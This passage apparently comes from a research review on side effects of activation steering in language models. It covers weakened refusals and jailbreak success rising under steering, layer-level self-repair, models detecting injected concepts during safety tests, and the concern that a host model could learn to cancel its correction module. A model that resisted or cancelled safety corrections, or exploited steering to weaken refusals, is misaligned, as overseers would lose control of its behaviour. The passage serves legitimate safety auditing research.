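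The judge then scored each feature as absent, moderate or strong. Three hosts, 11 question sets and 15 features gave 495 comparisons, of which 424 (86%) showed a significant change. Ambiguity rose in 94% of its comparisons, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Each comparison combined answers steered towards a behaviour with answers steered away from it, so the rise in ambiguity probably comes from the disturbance rather than the subject of any one vector.

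Changes in formality and evidence were less consistent. Steered answers were less formal in 46% of comparisons and more formal in 30%. They gave less evidence for their claims in 49% and more in 33%. Perplexity, the usual check on steered text, was only weakly to moderately related to any of the 15 features, so an operator who monitored only perplexity could easily have missed these changes.

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo some of these changes with a second vector:

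h′ = h + α·v + s·k·|α|·u

Here v is the original steering vector and α is its strength. The vector u is the average difference between answers in which a feature is strong and answers in which it is absent. The sign s, +1 or −1, determines whether the system adds or removes the feature, and k sets the size of the repair. For example, if steering has removed an answer's formality, the system adds the formality vector.

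The repair brought the feature back to its original level in about 78% of cases. In about 93%, the host still preferred the answer option that the original steering favoured. The repair worked more often when removing an unwanted feature (83%) than when restoring a lost one (74%). This gap was clearest for reasoning depth, where removing excess depth worked in 96% of cases and restoring lost depth in 63%. Repetition returned to its original level in only 48% of cases.

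The experiment made success easier than it would be in use. The researchers repaired only answers in which a feature had gone from absent to strong or the reverse, and an operator would first have to find such answers. For each answer, they tried up to seven, eight or nine values of k, depending on the host, and stopped at the first that worked. No single setting achieved 78%. They also repaired only six features, which did not include ambiguity, contradiction, metaphor or evidence, so the most consistent changes remain untreated. A person who read 484 of the successful repairs found no defects in 74% and repetition in 16%.

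### Harmless goals and weaker refusals

An unintended loss of refusals can be more dangerous than a change in formality. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests two vectors that a well-meaning developer might use. The first makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests. It comes from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply. The second makes the model answer in JSON, a data format that other software can read. It comes from the difference between prompts with and without a request for JSON.

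The compliance and JSON vectors both had their intended effects on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, but they also made all three models give more harmful answers to 400 direct requests from HarmBench. On Llama-3, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% and raised harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. Some increase in harmful answers was predictable, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. More surprisingly, the JSON vector raised harmful answers on Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%, while raising valid JSON from 61% to 74% of outputs.

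Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded in 77% of cases against unsteered Llama-2, 89% against the JSON-steered version and 95% against the compliance-steered version.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested nine vectors that had no obvious connection with refusal, such as those for openness, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. They applied them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests, both plain and with two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the vector and the model, steering raised the share of harmful answers by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

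These extremes come from the jailbreak tests. On plain requests, most changes were below 15 points, and the average over all vectors and strengths was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model. With 100 requests and a single run, those averages amount to two to four answers. Under the jailbreaks, the averages ranged from 1.4 to 20.6 points. The changes were not always harmful. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models refuse more, and one for opposing LGBTQ rights did the same but also made them refuse harmless requests.

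### Why refusals weaken

One proposed explanation is that steering changes the first few words of an answer. Models often begin a refusal with a stock phrase, and the rest of an answer tends to follow from its opening. A vector that favours a helpful or structured opening makes a refusing one less likely. Xiong and colleagues compared token probabilities with and without steering and found the largest differences at the start of the answer.

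Another explanation is that the added vector changes how the host represents the request. Suppose the host refuses when a score w·h is positive, where w is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding α·v to h changes the score by α·(w·v). If a harmful request scores 1.5 and the vector lowers the score by 2, to −0.5, the host treats the request as harmless.

As evidence, Xiong and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the hidden states. Steering with the compliance vector moved 61% of harmful requests to the harmless side of the map, and steering with the JSON vector moved 58%. But the mapping method distorts distances, so the line between the two sides may not match a boundary inside the model. The two shares are also nearly equal, although the compliance vector weakened refusals much more than the JSON vector did.

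Li and colleagues tested a related idea, that a vector's effect depends on its overlap with the host model's refusal direction. Under one of the jailbreaks, more overlap went with fewer harmful answers on five of the six models, with correlations between overlap and the change in harmful answers of −0.92 to −0.95. The smallest model showed this relationship only under the other jailbreak.

They then removed the overlapping part from each vector v:

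v′ = v − (v·r)·r

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. For v = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). If the overlap had caused the whole effect, removing it should have left the rate of harmful answers unchanged by steering. On the five larger models the effect shrank by only about 15–25% on average. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the part that they removed.

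In the cross-effect matrix, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its effect on refusals. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with margins of error that exclude all but a weak positive one. This conflicts with the correlation found in the jailbreak tests, but the two experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Only 16 of the 96 prompts behind each matrix entry were borderline-harmful, so most gave the model little reason to refuse, whereas every request in the jailbreak tests was harmful. The jailbreak correlations also rest on just nine vectors per model. Either way, low similarity to the refusal direction gives an operator only poor evidence that a vector is safe.

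### What standard benchmarks pick up

Other results look much more reassuring. Li and colleagues tested their steered models on MMLU and TriviaQA and describe performance as "virtually unchanged". In *SteeringSafety*, five steering methods changed reasoning scores by an average of less than 2% on each of three host models. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion while changing its MMLU score by no more than about 3 points.

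The first of these claims is weaker than it sounds. MMLU accuracy moved by up to 8.5 points on Llama-2-7B and up to 12.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, where some vectors raised it. Gemma-7B scored 22% with and without steering, which is no better than guessing, so the test could hardly have shown a loss. On all four Qwen models, the TriviaQA score was identical to the first decimal place in every steered setting, so either the vectors changed no answers or the test ran without them.

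MMLU can detect severe damage, as it did with Kishore's layer 7 module, but not more ambiguous answers or weaker refusals. Most checks also use English. Yang and colleagues found that for 11 of 13 methods, steering made answers lose more relevance to the question in four other languages than in English. For a vector made from average differences, the loss on a two-point scale was 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages.

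### Strength, gating or measurement

Differences in steering strength explain some of the disagreement. *SteeringSafety* normally uses a limit on KL divergence to reject any combination of layer and strength that shifts the host's token probabilities too far on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Steering the 70-billion-parameter host with another method lowered its MMLU score by 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion, and at higher strengths the score could fall below chance.

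Some side effects still matter when a vector is applied at low strength. Wolf and colleagues' quadratic loss nearly vanishes at low strengths, but the side effects in the cross-effect matrix were close to linear, so halving the strength roughly halves both the side effect and the benefit. Yang and colleagues saw another sign of a linear effect at low strengths, where some vectors improved scores they were not aimed at. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement, whereas a purely quadratic effect would be the same in both directions.

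Gating has a smaller and less reliable effect. *SteeringSafety* added the CAST gate to the unfiltered vectors and usually got fewer side effects for about the same benefit. With vectors against social bias, the gate opened too often because the questions about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a gated vector meant to reduce one kind of hallucination still made the model more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests. A badly placed boundary can also cause damage by itself. One method lowered the 70-billion-parameter host's MMLU score by 4 points when applied to compassion but by 16 when applied to honesty, because neutral text fell on the wrong side of the honesty boundary and was corrected unnecessarily.

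The choice of measurements probably matters most to what an audit finds. In *SteeringSafety*, steering vectors barely changed reasoning, but the same vectors at the same strengths shifted social behaviour and moral and political judgement by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5% on the other two hosts. Strength and gating cannot explain this gap, because the tests were run on the same steered models. Social behaviour, which includes flattering the user and prolonging the conversation, deteriorated by 76% in the worst case. Steering against hallucination moved one host's political answers to the left and another's to the right.

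Ong and colleagues' results separately support this view. They limited their vectors, with a few exceptions on Gemma-3-4B, to strengths that raised perplexity by no more than 20%, and still found side effects in a third to a half of all possible cases. An operator who tested only fluency would have approved nearly all of those settings.

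## Studies of how the host network reacts to an inserted change

Audits of side effects compare the text a host model produces with and without a correction. To find out why the text changes, researchers have to trace the inserted values through the layers after the injection point. These layers counteract some changes and amplify others. In many of the experiments, however, researchers removed or rescaled the host's own parts instead of inserting a correction that a developer might use.

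### What later layers do with an added vector

If a module adds a vector v at strength α to the hidden state h, the state after the last layer is

h_final = h + α·v + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers write. The vector stays in the running sum unless those layers cancel it. They don't read it directly, though, because in most models each attention block and MLP first normalizes its input.

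A simplified version of normalization divides the state by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a module adds (5, 2), the state becomes (8, 6), which has length 10 and normalizes to (0.8, 0.6). The module raised the second number from 4 to 6, but the next layer receives 0.6 instead of 0.8. Adding a large vector can therefore weaken information already in the stream.

Normalization also limits how strongly the later layers can respond. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that their response, R(α), stays within a fixed bound however large the steering strength α becomes. If that bound is 50 and the added vector has length 500, the later layers can cancel at most a tenth of the vector. The final normalization then shrinks the prompt's contribution, and the host favours similar tokens whatever the user asked. This may be one reason extreme steering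 produces repetitive text.

Attention heads transform the vector after it is inserted. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) works out what the heads copy from the vector and finds that each head turns a given vector into the same output on every prompt, apart from scaling. Multiplying one of the paper's vectors for Gemma 2 2B by the unembedding gave no meaningful words, but multiplying the heads' transformed versions of it did. Inspecting a vector on its own can therefore miss some of its effects on the model.

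The inserted change can also shift direction as it passes through later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared steering vectors trained at different layers to improve reasoning, which worked about equally well. When the change made by an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer, so the early vector did not work by reproducing the later one.

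*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures amplification by adding ten random pushes, each 1% as long as the hidden state, and dividing the resulting change in the logits by the size of the push. If a push of length 0.1 moves the logits by 0.5, the amplification is 5. The paper treats a high value as a sign that steering will be unpredictable. But random pushes may not show how the network reacts to a chosen vector, since random directions barely changed behaviour in the audit by Ong and colleagues.

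### Opposition between adjacent layers

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026; earlier version at NeurIPS 2025) measured how far each layer reverses the one before it. They calculated each layer's contribution by subtracting the hidden state before the layer from the hidden state after it, then computed the cosine similarity between the contributions of each pair of layers.

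A negative similarity means that the second layer's output points partly in the opposite direction to the first's. For example, if one layer writes (2, 1) and the next writes (−1, 1), the similarity is about −0.32. The two outputs add up to (1, 2), so the second layer has halved the first number and doubled the second.

Over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. The similarity between random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B's would rarely differ from zero by more than 0.03. The outputs of layers further apart mostly pointed in unrelated or similar directions, so almost all the opposition came from the next layer.

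The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because they use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. OLMo 7B did not show consistent opposition after 5% of its training, but did after 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever the similarity fell below −0.1. On Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks averaged 12.4 corrections per token and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts. The meaning of these tokens depends heavily on the surrounding text, which may explain why the host corrects them more.

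To check that the second layer responds to the first, the team scaled the first layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion, but it began to weaken once the contribution reached two or three times its normal size (the paper gives both figures). When the team removed the contribution completely, the second layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead, especially early in the network.

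The next layer opposes some changes more than others. The team calculated the layer's response to small changes along the fifty strongest directions in each contribution. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5. A response of −1 removes a change along that direction, while +0.5 increases it by half. A correction with 4 units along a direction of each kind would come out of the next layer with 0 units along the first and 6 along the second.

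Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this opposition explains why steering often needs very large vectors, and they propose steering along directions that the next layer does not counteract. But they changed only the size of a layer's own output and never inserted a steering vector or a trained module. An inserted vector may already lie mostly along directions that the next layer does not counteract. A simple test is whether GPT-2 and Phi need smaller vectors, relative to their activations, than Llama or Gemma, as they should if the opposition is the main obstacle.

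### Self-repair after a part goes missing

Earlier researchers studied the host's reactions by removing parts of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, with that layer's output for a different prompt. They used 1,209 prompts about facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the host's top answer, and late MLPs that had been lowering that answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit.

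Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and tested several model families on ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. Self-repair appeared in all the model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the host network did better without the head.

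Part of the self-repair came from normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as rough. They warned that other self-repair might also be an artifact of putting the host into states that no input would produce.

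A newer explanation is that the opposition exists before anyone removes anything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for the answer, and varied that signal in steps. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal values, at 0 they carried no information about the answer, and at −1 they had the values for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later part to the original answer followed a straight line:

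contribution = own + γ·λ

With own = 1 and γ = −3, the part contributes −2 at λ = 1, 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. The part already opposes the signal when the signal is present, so its contribution rises when the signal is removed, which makes it look like a backup switching on.

This line described 68 of the 81 later parts tested. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues had selected parts linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio may differ elsewhere. This experiment is more like inserting a correction than removing a head is, because λ = −1 supplies the signal for a different answer. The opposing parts then push the output back towards the original answer. Beyond −1 their response levels off, so a strong enough correction could still overcome them.

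The role of normalization remains disputed. In the true-or-false task, it explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that backup heads kept about 80% of their growth when the researchers froze normalization. Removing other groups of heads did similar damage but did not trigger these backups, so they respond to the loss of particular heads. Rushing and Nanda studied different heads on a much wider range of text, which may explain their higher figure.

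### Activations outside the normal range

During training, each layer receives only the activations that earlier layers produce. A module can create states that no prompt would, and the later layers were not trained on these. Xu and colleagues build this concern into their theory by assuming that the host becomes less capable as a larger vector moves its state further from normal ones. The assumption fits the observed decline at high strengths, but this doesn't establish that unfamiliar states cause the decline.

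Small changes to a host model's hidden state usually have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's hidden state to another's and found wide regions in which the output barely changed, with sharp boundaries between them. An untrained model had no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates a hidden state without changing its length, which separates the effect of a change's direction from the effect of its size.

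Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether a host responds differently to artificial states than to real ones. They created random states with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Real states usually grew slightly longer as they passed through a group of layers, while the artificial ones tended to shrink at many layers. At the layers where this difference best separated the two kinds, the AUROC was 0.965 on Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 on OLMo 3 7B.

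After more layers, the artificial states began to grow at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. The result suggests that the host moves unusual states towards more familiar ones, but a state that looks normal could still carry the wrong information.

One study describes a model's normal states as lying in "basins", regions that draw nearby states together, and steering as a push from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the state of a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Adjusting the strength for each state so that it landed in the basin for Chinese reduced the number of non-Chinese tokens by 19% compared with a fixed strength. A fixed vector may therefore fail partly because it moves some states too little to cross the boundary and others too far.

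The effect of steering on fluency depends on its strength. In *VISPA* (2026), steering towards particular values raised perplexity only from 13.98 to 16.05. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tested seven styles of question, and five became clearer while fluency stayed high. At large strengths, fluency fell. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the intended effect levelled off as strength increased, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) points out that perplexity can mislead, since a text that repeats one phrase is easy to predict and may score well.

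These results show damage at high strengths, but they don't prove that unfamiliar activations cause it. The best evidence that they do comes from *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), which trained a separate network on normal activations and used it to move steered states back towards the normal range. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this combined fluency and the desired concept better than steering alone. However, the repair may also have restored information about the prompt that a large vector had drowned out, since vectors in these experiments often had to be as long as the activation itself.

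Unfamiliar inputs can break a host model even without steering. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, report that feeding a model the average of several tokens' embeddings, instead of a single token's embedding, quickly ruins its fluency. They therefore used such averages only to calculate their edits, not to generate text.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

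A host can also resist steering visibly, by restarting its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 questions, such as how to calculate a probability. At every generated token, they added a sparse autoencoder direction for an unrelated subject, at a strength set so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

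In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved its score in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their scores in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The experiment can't show whether size explains the difference, because the models also differed in design and training. It also wouldn't detect a recovery without an explicit restart.

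The restart doesn't require the host to detect the vector, because off-topic text alone can prompt it. When McKenzie and colleagues gave unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases. The vector made correction harder. In a matched test with steering, the model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about 50% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 95% without steering.

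It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic while steering continues. The team examined 447 recoveries and scored three kinds of steered text for relevance. Text with no on-topic beginning scored 8.7, text that followed an unsteered on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. Having earlier on-topic text to continue from therefore explains about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because a case counts as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher, and the other continuations did not have to pass such a test.

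The team also found 26 autoencoder directions linked to self-correction. Setting them to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting similar random directions to zero gave a rate of 4.2%. Telling the model to return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting raised the rate to 14.8%.

This could help a host withstand an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could also undo a useful correction. McKenzie and colleagues used vectors chosen to spoil the answer and did not test safety corrections. A vector that makes an answer more truthful or polite would be less likely to trigger a restart, so the 3.8% rate is weak evidence of how often a well-designed correction would fail.

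### Reports of injected concepts

Some models can report an inserted vector before it has visibly affected their text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in four steps:

1. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector for the concept.
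2. A prompt explained that researchers might inject a "thought" into the model's activations.
3. Lindsey added the vector at one layer and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.
4. A judge model counted a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word and named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, none of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. Models without the final stages of training gave many false alarms, as did some versions trained to avoid refusals.

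A vector could produce the right answer just by making the model say "yes" more often. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. At high strengths, the model tended to write about the concept without reporting an injection, and eventually produced garbled text.

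Whether a model reports an inserted concept depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Including a document with arguments that such introspection is possible helped raise detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. The hidden states contained clear signs of detection even when the model denied any injection, but the last layers weakened those signs. A host's denial is therefore poor evidence that it did not detect an insertion internally.

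Training can make detection much more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors and tested them on new concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on clean inputs. Yet the trained models were easier to steer than the originals on both factual and safety tests, so detecting a vector did not help them resist it. The more immediate problem for developers may be that, during a safety test with a module attached, the host can detect that something has changed.

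### Training a host together with its module

A frozen host can't adapt to its module, but a host trained together with its module might learn to cancel or bypass it. In the simplest case, the module always adds a vector v and the next layer has an adjustable bias. Training could add −v to that bias, and everything after the bias would run as if the module were off.

Whether training would teach the host to cancel the module's correction depends on how the correction affects the loss. If it raises the loss, cancelling it is an easy way to improve. If it lowers the loss, training wouldn't favour cancelling it, but the host may learn the same behaviour itself and make the module redundant.

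The evidence for this worry is indirect and mixed. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of one attention head increased during fine-tuning on a language task, with no module attached. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* reports that instruction tuning makes models more resistant to steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detection training made models less resistant, though it rewarded accurate reports and did not reward resistance.

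McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of answers that go off topic and then recover. The trained model restarted its answers more often under steering, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed the same. No steering vector was active during that training, and they leave open whether training with one active would teach the host real resistance.

Steerling-8B, which has built-in concepts, is a closer case. Basu and colleagues found that nearly all of its concept activations were near zero, which might mean that the model had learned to send most information through its unnamed parts. But the other 0.08% amount to about 26 concepts active at once, which could be plenty for a single token.

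To test directly whether a host adapts to a module during training, researchers would train one copy of the host with the module on and another on the same data without it, then measure the module's effect on both copies at the same strength. If the effect were weaker on the first copy, they would also need to run that copy with the module off. A host that had absorbed the correction would still show the corrected behaviour, while one that had learned to cancel the module would move away from that behaviour.
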